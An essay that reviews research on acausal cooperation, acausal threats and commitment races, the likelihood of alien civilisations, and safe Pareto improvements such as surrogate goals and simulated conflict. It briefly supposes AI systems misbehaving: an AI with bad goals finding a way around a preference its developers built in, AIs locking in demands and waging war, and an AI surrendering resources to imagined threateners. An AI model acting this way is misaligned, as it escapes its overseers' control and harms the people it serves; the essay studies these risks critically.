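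Oesterheld thinks a decision theory leaves room for almost any values, and Nguyen and colleagues expect successful reasoners to converge on similar methods. The little evidence about people is not encouraging for ECL. When Hofstadter ran his game, fourteen of the twenty players defected. Of the six who cooperated, one had flipped a coin and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. In other experiments, players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected and 84 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63 per cent when they didn't know. People may be treating their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though the usual explanation is that they are irrational. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people who take acausal reasoning seriously do not correlate strongly with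 the average person.

The case is better for AI systems. Developers could give two instances of one model different goals and leave everything else about their reasoning the same, which is what ECL requires. But those instances would be on Earth, where they could communicate. This doesn't show that our AI systems would resemble those of a civilisation that built its machines differently.

### What the distant agents want

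To help a distant agent, we have to know something about its values and be able to serve them. Oesterheld describes several kinds of values that would rule out trade. A species might care only about its own members, none of whom live here. A civilisation of brilliant mathematicians might want only new theorems, and would already have found any we could offer. If a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples each have a hundred tons of steel, neither can help the other without losing as much as the other gains.

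Oesterheld thinks such cases are uncommon and that we can make educated guesses about the rest. Evolution probably shapes values in similar ways in many places. An agent interested in ECL must also care about what happens far away, so it is more likely to value something like happiness than a local custom. If the values of evolved beings lie close together, small mistakes would matter little, because help that didn't suit one civilisation would benefit another. If the values form small, isolated clusters, even a slight mistake may mean the help benefits nobody. Oesterheld doesn't know which is the case.

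Even if we knew everyone's values perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine them. Oesterheld recommends that all participants pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, but such a sum has no natural scale. Multiplying the numbers that represent one agent's preferences by 100 doesn't change what that agent would choose, but it lets that agent's goals dominate the sum.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the problem as one of bargaining. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. Rescaling the agents' utility functions doesn't change this outcome, and agents who can't communicate might all settle on it because it stands out. But it is not always stable. For example, it might give three agents 8 units each when two of them could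 get 10 each by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein also leaves open how to model what agents would do without ECL, which affects how much each agent gains.

One researcher who tried to model acausal trade in detail expected subtle theoretical problems but found mostly practical ones. A trader can only imagine its partners, so everything it believes about them is guesswork. They may have incompatible goals, different ideas of what is fair, or designers who deliberately built them not to trade. Losing members also reduces what the remaining members contribute. If each member contributes in proportion to the number of others, halving the membership halves each contribution, and the total falls to a quarter. The researcher thought trade might still happen if the number of possible partners were absurdly large.

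Oesterheld's answer to most of this is to leave the details to later AI systems and focus on making sure they can reason well about decision theory. People would then not have to guess at alien values, but they would still need to know what good reasoning is. Carlsmith, whom Buhler quotes, suspects that attempts to influence the multiverse with our present understanding "will end up looking very misguided in hindsight", even if the decision theory behind them turns out to be right.

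### Whether anyone would threaten an agent that refuses

ECL differs from the deals and threats that worry the acausal safety team. In ECL, agents expect others to choose as they do because they are similar. In acausal trade as usually discussed, two quite different agents model each other and respond to what they find. They must avoid an endless loop of mutual simulation, which Critch hopes to escape with proofs. Oesterheld thinks humans can use similarity but notes that people generally discuss mutual modelling only for superintelligent AI. So the danger of acausal threats could be the same whether or not ECL works.

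The main reason to doubt that such threats would work is that nobody has a reason to threaten an agent known to ignore threats. In the earlier example, Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 and demands $1,000 not to. If she thinks he will pay with probability *q*, the threat is worth 1,000*q* − 500(1 − *q*) dollars to her, which is positive only if *q* is above one third. If she knows that Bob always refuses, she expects to lose $500 by threatening him.

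The protection depends on what Alice knows. If she can't tell Bob from a crowd of possible targets, she will consider how many of them pay. If 40 per cent do, she gains an average of $100 per threat, and Bob loses everything even though he would never have paid. Correlation might help him. If he treats his refusal as evidence that similar targets also refuse, he might lower his estimate of the share who pay to 30 per cent, at which point he would expect Alice to lose an average of $50 per threat. EDT can therefore give an agent a reason to refuse threats as well as to give in.

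Refusing also does not protect against someone who would carry out the threat anyway, from spite or because of an earlier commitment. Both sides therefore have a motive to commit first. If either Alice or Bob visibly commits first, the other does better to give way. If each commits without taking account of the other, Alice presses the button and both lose. Researchers call such situations commitment races.

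Between agents who can't communicate, being first means settling on a policy before considering the other side's, so that the other side has to adapt. Which agent acts earlier in time matters little. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit early, while they still understand little, and one that does so may bind itself to a disastrous policy.

Some decision theories build in a form of commitment. In Oesterheld's example, a being called Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying seems only to lose you $100. An "updateless" agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned the result. Such an agent could likewise refuse a threat even when giving in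 would by then leave it better off.

This doesn't end the race, because an updateless threatener could carry out its threats for a similar reason. Each side's best policy still depends on the other's, and the two sides have no agreed starting point from which to choose.

Commitment races seem to arise in mutual modelling, not in ECL. According to a remark on the page of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a collection of common objections and answers, the concept doesn't make much sense for ECL alone, though the remark's writer couldn't say clearly why. A likely reason is that agents in ECL don't adapt to one another. An agent that committed to demanding more than its share would only have evidence that similar agents were doing the same.

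Acausal threats therefore look possible in principle but hard to make. The threatening agent needs a target that it can model in detail and that might give in, and the target needs to understand the threat well enough to respond. There may be far too many conceivable agents for even a superintelligence to model individually, and a target that considers one of them should also consider the others, which may demand the opposite. But an AI that reasoned badly enough could still give up resources to a threatener that doesn't exist or would never have acted. Preventing that mistake requires much weaker assumptions than a theory of acausal bargaining does, and these objections weaken that part of the acausal safety team's programme least.

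### What any of this means for suffering

Some people who take ECL seriously doubt that it matters for s-risks. The advocate of s-risk research who argued that every AI would have a selfish reason to adopt a solution to conflict considers ECL extremely important and thinks it might even solve ethics. But this advocate would be "hard pressed" to say how ECL could influence thinking about s-risks, and prefers to work on ordinary conflict, which has happened throughout history and requires speculation only about how it applies to AI. Another participant in that discussion thought the most important s-risk might come from an AI elsewhere in the multiverse blackmailing our AI into torturing people, but a third found this idea absurd.

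Buhler's critique uses the example of a young woman who wants to spend her career reducing s-risks and wonders whether ECL should change her plans. He concludes that she should carry on as before, because she cannot reliably find out what her distant counterparts want. He has since said that the piece does not necessarily reflect his current views and that he has come to doubt other speculative projects too. CLR's *Overview* of research on ECL states that the subject is "not currently one of our research priorities".

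If Buhler is wrong and ECL does give practical guidance, it may not favour work on suffering. In Oesterheld's first example, a person who cares only about suffering spends resources on art, science and happy lives instead, because of ECL. That person would hope that agents elsewhere were relieving suffering in return, but would never find out whether they were.

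## Whether other civilisations exist and could be fought

A war with aliens would require another civilisation within physical reach of ours, but it would not depend on evidential decision theory or a multiverse. Research today would be useful only if people could also influence how the meeting goes. Astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation, and people have disagreed about what this means since at least 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?"

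### The chance that we are alone

Attempts to answer Fermi often start with the Drake equation, which estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

*N* = *R* × *p* × *h* × *l* × *i* × *c* × *L*

Here *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *p* is the share of stars with planets, and *h* is the number of habitable planets around each such star. Life begins on a share *l* of those planets, intelligence evolves on a share *i* of those with life, and a share *c* of intelligent species become detectable. *L* is the number of years they stay detectable.

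In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle arises because people usually enter a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. They imagine that nine factors determine whether a star produces a civilisation, and that all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, about 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

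The most uncertain factor in the Drake equation is how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give it a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is a generous estimate. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. The table shows how the chance that we are alone changes with the evidence considered.

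| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has permanently settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening for signals has told us little, because astronomers have checked so few stars. The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence against other civilisations in the galaxy, if some of them would spread through it and we would notice.

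Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, makes the kind of argument that Sandberg and colleagues criticise. He argues that we are almost certainly not alone, because the universe would contain billions of civilisations if intelligent life arose on just 1 per cent of Earth-like planets. But nobody knows whether the share is anywhere near 1 per cent. Someone with good evidence that life starts easily could reject the distribution that Sandberg and colleagues use, but they would need a great deal of such evidence to rule out an empty galaxy.

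These figures don't directly give the chance of meeting another civilisation. The Drake equation counts civilisations that exist now, and one we meet in the future may not have evolved yet. A civilisation from Earth could also only ever reach about 4.5 per cent of the observable universe by volume.

### Grabby civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues estimate when civilisations would meet. They model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another civilisation displaces them. The model has three parameters: how the chance of a new civilisation grows over time, how often civilisations appear, and how fast they expand.

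The growth parameter comes from the idea of a hard step, a stage of evolution that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life must complete *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing within time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce advanced life as one habitable for 5 billion.

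Earth's history gives a rough idea of *n*, the number of hard steps. On planets where life completes every hard step in time, the steps tend to divide the habitable period into equal intervals, including the one after the last step. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain. That suggests about five intervals and therefore four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which instead suggests twelve or thirteen steps. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate in their model and consider three to twelve plausible.

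With that many steps, humans seem to have arrived strangely early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long. If their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilisations impose a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any that does must arise early.

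The grabby aliens model estimates how often grabby civilisations appear by treating today's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin, since ours might become one. It estimates how fast they expand from the fact that we see none. We would see slow expanders as enormous patches in the sky, but civilisations travelling at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did, so few young civilisations would see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light therefore fit the evidence badly.

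Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Even in the more crowded of two scenarios they describe in detail, the chance of a meeting within about 6 million years is only 1 per cent.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that an expanding civilisation would be visible. The lack of galaxies that show signs of enormous energy use suggests that the most visible civilisations are rare or absent, but machines could still be spreading quietly. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the changes caused by expansion might be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, we could not infer how fast civilisations expand from an empty-looking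 sky, and astronomers might one day find faint circular borders in it.

### How the answer depends on anthropics

The results of Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (CLR, 2022) depend heavily on anthropics, the study of what we can infer from the fact that we exist and from where we find ourselves.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should reason as if one were a random pick from all possible observers, which favours theories with more observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were a random pick from the actual observers in some chosen group, which favours theories on which observers like us make up a larger share of that group.

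Suppose two theories seem equally likely before we consider our own existence. On the first, ours is the only civilisation. On the second, there are 1,000 civilisations of equal size, 100 of which arose in circumstances like ours. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of the second theory rises to 99 per cent, because it contains a hundred times as many civilisations like ours. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the share of civilisations like ours matters instead of the number. That share is a tenth on the second theory and 100 per cent on the first, so the probability that we are alone rises to 91 per cent.

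Cook's full model also gives sharply divided results. The table shows the probability that we are alone in the observable universe under three sets of starting assumptions about how easily intelligent life evolves.

| Anthropic assumption | Life evolves easily | Middle case | Life rarely evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only observers in civilisations that are not yet grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
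| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The middle row contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used the same version of SSA. Cook points out that humans would not be early if planets around long-lived stars were uninhabitable, and this explanation requires no aliens. Hanson and colleagues argued that all such planets would be barren only if advanced life had to follow a path much like Earth's. For example, most of the problems expected on these planets would hardly matter on an ocean-covered world. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the probability that we are alone fell to between 40 and 59 per cent, depending on whether we would have noticed distant grabby civilisations. Barta (2023) also argues against the grabby hypothesis on anthropic grounds in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*.

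Cook prefers to ask how to act instead of what to believe. If exact copies of us elsewhere make the same choices, those choices matter most in universes that contain many copies with large futures ahead of them. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should then act as if neighbouring civilisations almost certainly exist, while someone who wants to maximise average welfare should usually act as if they don't. Telescopes could help settle whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable, but not which anthropic assumption is correct.

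### Attack, defence and bargaining

Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilisations would fight when they met or keep peaceful borders. Naudé expects hostility and presents the "dark forest" argument, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. The argument is that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak neighbour might quickly become strong, so it is safest to hide and to destroy anyone who reveals themselves.

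Naudé supports this with a simple game. Aliens who detect a signal from Earth can reply, stay silent or strike. If they strike, Earth loses everything and they gain some security, while every other outcome is worth nothing to either side. Striking is best for the aliens only because the game gives it no drawbacks and gives friendly contact no value. Suppose instead that removing a future rival is worth 10 to the aliens, launching the attack loses them 1, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack reveals them to a third civilisation, which inflicts a loss of 100. The expected value of the strike is then 10 − 1 − 20 = −11. Naudé mentions the danger of exposure but leaves it out of the payoffs.

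A surprise attack on a single planet could well succeed. A one-kilogram object moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 28 million tonnes of TNT. If someone launched it from ten light years away, light from the launch would arrive only about thirteen months before the object. Planets also move along predictable paths, so they are easy targets.

Grabby civilisations would be much harder to destroy. By the time they met, each might hold many thousands of galaxies, and whatever survived a first strike could retaliate. Defenders could use the matter and energy around them, while attackers would have to bring theirs or seize it on the way. This seems to favour defence, although nobody knows what weapons such civilisations would have. Cook mentions that an attacker might be able to defeat any defence by triggering the collapse of the vacuum of space, if the vacuum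 is unstable. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including the attacker, so it would be more useful for threats than for conquest.

Distance would complicate bargaining, but the worst delays would be within each civilisation. Suppose two civilisations a billion light years apart start expanding at the same time, at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, their frontiers meet after a billion years. The settlers at each frontier first see the other civilisation about 333 million years before they meet. Messages between the frontiers take less time as they approach each other, and at the border the two sides can talk almost instantly. But the inhabitants of each home world learn that they have a neighbour only when the frontiers meet, and any instructions they then send take another 500 million years to reach the border.

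The settlers would therefore have to bargain on their own authority or follow instructions written before anyone knew about the neighbours. Fixed instructions could easily recreate the problem of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource. An AI could avoid this by sending copies of itself to the frontier with full power to negotiate, and copies at the border could inspect one another. But the copies might change over hundreds of millions of years, and a treaty with one colony might not bind the next.

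If bargaining failed, a war over empty galaxies might waste resources without causing much suffering, so threats to create suffering minds would again be the greater danger. Suffering could also begin long before any meeting, in simulations that a civilisation might run to predict its neighbours' behaviour. Cook cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our local supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10²⁹ human lives every second. One part in 10¹⁷ of that capacity, used for one second, could simulate a trillion lives, more than the number of humans who have ever lived. A civilisation with no neighbours might still run such simulations if it suspected that it had some.

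### Preparing for a meeting so far away

Cook acknowledges an obvious objection to acting on any of this. Our descendants probably won't see a grabby civilisation for hundreds of millions of years. By then they should have far better technology and understanding, and the effects of anything we do now may have disappeared. In the scenario that best fits Cook's evidence, the chance that light from such a civilisation reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

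A radio message from a quieter civilisation could arrive sooner. Naudé describes a hostile broadcast containing a program that would take over the computers of whoever downloaded it. Cook cites an admittedly "non-robust" estimate that the search for alien signals has a 0.1 to 0.2 per cent chance of directly causing human extinction within a thousand years. This danger is a reason to handle signals carefully, but not to research bargaining.

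Cook answers the objection by arguing that humanity will probably hand control of the future to an AI, whose values, decision theory or commitments may then become permanent. If so, people who influence the design of early systems could also influence a meeting with another civilisation in the distant future.

Early features of AI would have to be extremely durable to affect a meeting with another civilisation. Suppose the meeting is 500 million years away and a feature has a one in a million chance of changing in any thousand years. It would then have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting until the meeting. If the chance of change is ten times as high, that falls to 0.7 per cent. Moving from SIA to Cook's middle case under SSA reduces the probability of having neighbours from nearly 100 per cent to about 15 per cent. The case for acting now is therefore more sensitive to how long early features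 of AI last than to the dispute over anthropics.

The danger of change need not be spread evenly over time. An AI might revise itself often in its first few centuries and then keep perfect copies of the result. But it would have hundreds of millions of years to study bargaining, and it would presumably correct anything it recognised as a mistake. People's actions now could matter only through features that the AI didn't want to change or had made itself unable to change, such as its basic goals or an irrevocable commitment.

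The same features would affect how AI systems treat each other on Earth this century. The possibility that other civilisations exist makes it somewhat more valuable to get these features right, but it gives little reason for a separate research programme on wars with them.

Cook's own toy model suggests that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should give crowded universes less weight. In it, each civilisation either keeps to itself or fights for everything within reach, and the losers of a war keep nothing. Such wars waste resources on average, so there is less to gain in a crowded universe, and if war is likely enough, a welfare maximiser should act as if there are no neighbours. But the model counts lost resources instead of suffering, and treats the chance of war as fixed. Anyone who could reduce that chance might reasonably care most about the universes where war is likely.

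### Neighbours as a reason to change AI now

Some people think the possibility of other civilisations should affect AI policy or design today. Naudé recommends developing AI faster, so that humanity can defend itself and expand before others do. But a head start of a few decades would make almost no difference in a race that lasts hundreds of millions of years. Cook calculates that if humanity expanded at half the speed of light, starting a century later would reduce the volume it could reach by about two parts in 100 million. A tiny increase in the risk of losing control of AI would outweigh that loss.

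Maxime Riché draws a different lesson in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. If other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources that ours could have taken, and would use them about as well, human extinction would be a smaller loss than people usually assume. Making sure that any civilisation we create is a good one would then matter more. Riché suggests giving early AI systems a preference against colonising space, which developers could remove once they knew the systems were safe. If alignment failed, the AI would leave the rest of the universe to others and would be unlikely to fight anyone over distant galaxies.

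Riché uses Cook's results to estimate that other civilisations would eventually take about 84 per cent of the resources that humanity would otherwise have used. But this estimate gives extra weight to universes containing many exact copies of us, so it depends on one of the disputed acausal premises. Riché finds that the idea mostly fails under ordinary causal decision theory. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

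There is even less evidence that other civilisations would use the resources well. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes DiGiovanni's warning that we have only one example to judge from, ourselves. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they have also built factory farms. A compassionate civilisation might prevent more suffering than its neighbours, but its compassion would also make it a better target for threats. The proposed preference against colonising space would be valuable mainly if the AI's goals were bad, and an AI with bad goals might find a way around it.

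Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on aliens nearby. He calls their existence in the observable universe "arguably not even likely". But he thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They could be superintelligent AIs elsewhere in an infinite universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. These beings may have agreed on norms, and Bostrom argues that we should build superintelligence to respect those norms. He compares humanity to a passenger in a train's sleeping compartment who may have a moral reason to leave the window open if all the others want it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. We may also have a selfish reason to comply, because the host could one day affect things we care about.

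An AI of this kind would be modest and cooperative, and would try to reduce conflict between others. Bostrom suggests it may be easier to build an AI with these traits than one fully aligned with human wishes. He also thinks the host might object to any delay that greatly increased the chance that we never build superintelligence. The host would be less concerned if a developer with a long lead paused for six months to check its safety measures than if a global ban risked becoming permanent.

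Even if a cosmic host exists, we may have no idea what it wants. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a religious response to Bostrom's paper, treats that paper as evidence that people can't consistently trust in a superhuman future while denying that anything like God already exists. But a god and an alien AI could want very different things. Bostrom finds it unclear whether the host would prefer an AI aligned with humans to an unaligned one. If most members of the host were unaligned AIs that happened to share a goal, they might welcome another unaligned AI.

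The decision could perhaps wait, because a superintelligence would be much better than humans at working out the norms. Bostrom accepts that it would probably follow them if that served its interests. But if the reasons for following them are purely moral, it would do so only if it cared about morality, which could depend on how people build it. He adds that the host might care about the choices we make while still ignorant, as people sometimes judge a rule by whether they would accept it before knowing their own place in society.

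Bostrom suggests building an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy, which he thinks other civilisations would prefer. This would be useful even if there were no host. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, but an AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent. It would therefore be more willing to gamble on a war, whether against aliens or a rival on Earth. Building an AI to defer to the host would be riskier. If it believed it owed obedience to some distant power, it might give up resources to one that didn't exist, which is the kind of mistake that acausal safety research is meant to prevent.

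## What bargaining research has achieved so far

Research on conflict between AI systems deserves priority only if it can make that conflict less harmful, however likely the conflict is. The best evidence that it can comes from work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). According to CLR's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann described it publicly in 2017 and named it "surrogate goals". Since 2021, a few researchers have developed the idea into a series of theorems.

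### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

An SPI lets agents bargain as they would have done anyway and changes only what happens if they fail.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal to attract threats. In the earlier example of extortion, Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to. Suppose Bob has an AI bargain for him, and he has designed it to object to a platinum sphere of a certain size exactly as strongly as to losing his money. If Alice can make such a sphere for $490, she will threaten to do that instead. If the AI pays, Alice and Bob end up where they would have been anyway. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she saves $10 and Bob keeps his money. The same method might redirect a threat to create suffering towards something harmless.

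The AI must be as willing to give in to threats against the spheres as it was to threats against the money, a property that DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. If it gave in more often, Alice would have more reason to make threats, and if it gave in less often, she would go back to threatening the money. DiGiovanni adds that the AI doesn't have to care about spheres, as long as it reliably responds to threats as if it did.

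Simulated conflict is another kind of SPI. In the earlier example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent, war destroys half the resource and each AI expects only 25 of the 100 units. Suppose they had agreed beforehand that if their demands clashed, they would simulate the war and give the resource to the simulated winner. Each would still win half the time, but nothing would be destroyed, so each would expect 50 units. Neither would have to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair split.

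An SPI may also leave a conflict in place and remove only the worst part of it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They might agree that if their demands clash, each will try to seize control without using such a device. One will still lose, but both prefer this to the doomsday device being used.

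### Delegates in the desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gave the idea its first rigorous treatment. In its main example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better whatever the other side does. If both countries raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

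The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table compares the payoffs, with the first country's listed first.

| What the commissions choose | With armies | Without armies | What the commissions are told to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
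| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and the other outcomes stay the same. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have followed one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can tell that they will be at least as well off without knowing these probabilities.

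The argument makes two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions fairly weak but acknowledge that names can matter. People often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and an unarmed demand might not stand out in the same way as an armed one.

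Each country must also be sure that the other has given matching instructions, because a country that hasn't could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if each country's instructions can depend on the other's, neither gains by departing from an SPI. This holds as long as the commissions' usual play gives each country at least what it could secure for itself against a hostile opponent.

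Deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is provably NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as games get larger. The problem becomes easy if the commissions can choose between tokens, which the countries then translate into any mixture of real outcomes.

The safety requirement rules out some deals that would benefit both sides on average. Suppose a game usually gives one side 4 and the other 0, and each side is equally likely to get the 4, so each expects 2. Both would expect to do better with an outcome worth 3 to each, but no safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can guarantee it, because the side that would have received 4 would be worse off.

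Oesterheld later pointed out that although a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is better for everyone than the usual instructions, one party might do better still with a third set of instructions. A rational agent therefore might not choose the SPI.

### Agents with expectations about each other

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider this question for agents who assign probabilities to what others will do. Each agent submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting.

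DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. Such a program first works out what would happen if both sides played as they originally intended. If the result would be wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes an improvement, and if the proposals match, they adopt that improvement. Otherwise both play as they originally intended. An agent loses nothing by submitting such a program if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

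But the two proposals might not match. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the shared outcomes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, agents who choose what seems best to them can each be sure of at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

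In the 60 per cent example, suppose the only efficient outcomes are an even split and the two in which one side gives in. The lowest payoff is then 40 units, so each side is guaranteed at least that much, compared with the 25 it expects from war. But if one side could also take everything, the lowest payoff would be zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing better than war. The guarantee is more valuable against a threat to create suffering, because even complete surrender may be far better than having the threat carried out.

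This works because the fallback gives a stubborn opponent no more than it would get by giving in, so the opponent has no reason to be stubborn. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their method can't always guarantee more than this minimum.

The theorem requires agents to read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently. They must also be certain that offering the fallback will not make anyone bargain harder. In his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the independence condition may not be essential. He also says that the published method needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The fix seems straightforward to him, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

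### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is difficult to prove what an AI is really trying to achieve, and it may be impossible to prove this about a government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check by watching what happens.

In one example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. Before acting, they agree on what they will actually do for each possible pair of choices, which may involve a lottery. Each country then writes down its choice, and they reveal the choices together. The agreement turns any payoff of *v* in the original dispute into 0.6*v* + 2. A payoff of 5, the highest that either country could normally expect, stays at 5, while 2 becomes 3.2 and 0 becomes 2. The payoffs stay in the same order and the gaps between them stay in proportion,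 so the countries should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. They can play this game without delegates, and nobody has to inspect anyone's motives.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can quickly determine whether such an agreement exists. If the countries can only promise not to use certain options, as in ordinary disarmament, finding a safe Pareto improvement is again NP-complete.

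The method still needs something to make the countries keep their promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest courts or the fear of losing a good reputation. These might work between companies, but no court has power over two superintelligent AIs, and agents who can never observe each other could not use the method.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends safe Pareto improvements to more games by letting players destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other or sell a bet to an outsider. In a game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or not. If neither swerves, each gets −9. Every other outcome is worth 6 to the two of them together. With the bet, the drivers write down their choices but never actually crash, so they always have 6 to share. If the choices they wrote down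 would have caused a crash, they pay the outsider 24, which leaves them with −18 between them, the same as if they had crashed.

If each driver refuses to swerve one time in six, the papers show a crash one time in 36, and the bet is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers can sell it for that price in advance, which raises their combined average from 5.33 to 6. This is an SPI only if the sale doesn't change how they play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price until the game is over.

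One study compared different kinds of safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made SPIs much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Random games are a fair way to compare the methods, but disputes between real AI systems won't have randomly chosen payoffs, so the results don't show how often an SPI would be available in practice. Payments also make most sense when both sides value the same thing. An AI that cares only about preventing suffering may have little use for a hostile AI's payments.

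*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a third party who decides which game others will play. This could suit an institution that wants to set rules for AI systems but can't predict how the systems will behave under those rules.

### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI makes conflict less harmful, which may tempt an agent to demand more. In the 60 per cent example, suppose an AI thinks its rival is equally likely to lock in its demand or stay flexible. Without an SPI, locking in is worth 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 42.5, and staying flexible is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 45, so the AI stays flexible. Suppose instead that it has adopted simulated conflict and expects half of all locked-in rivals to honour it. A clash is then worth 37.5 on average, which raises the value of locking in to 48.75, so the AI locks in. If its rival has also locked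 in but hasn't adopted the SPI, they fight a real war, and the AI expects 25 units when it could have had 40 by giving in.

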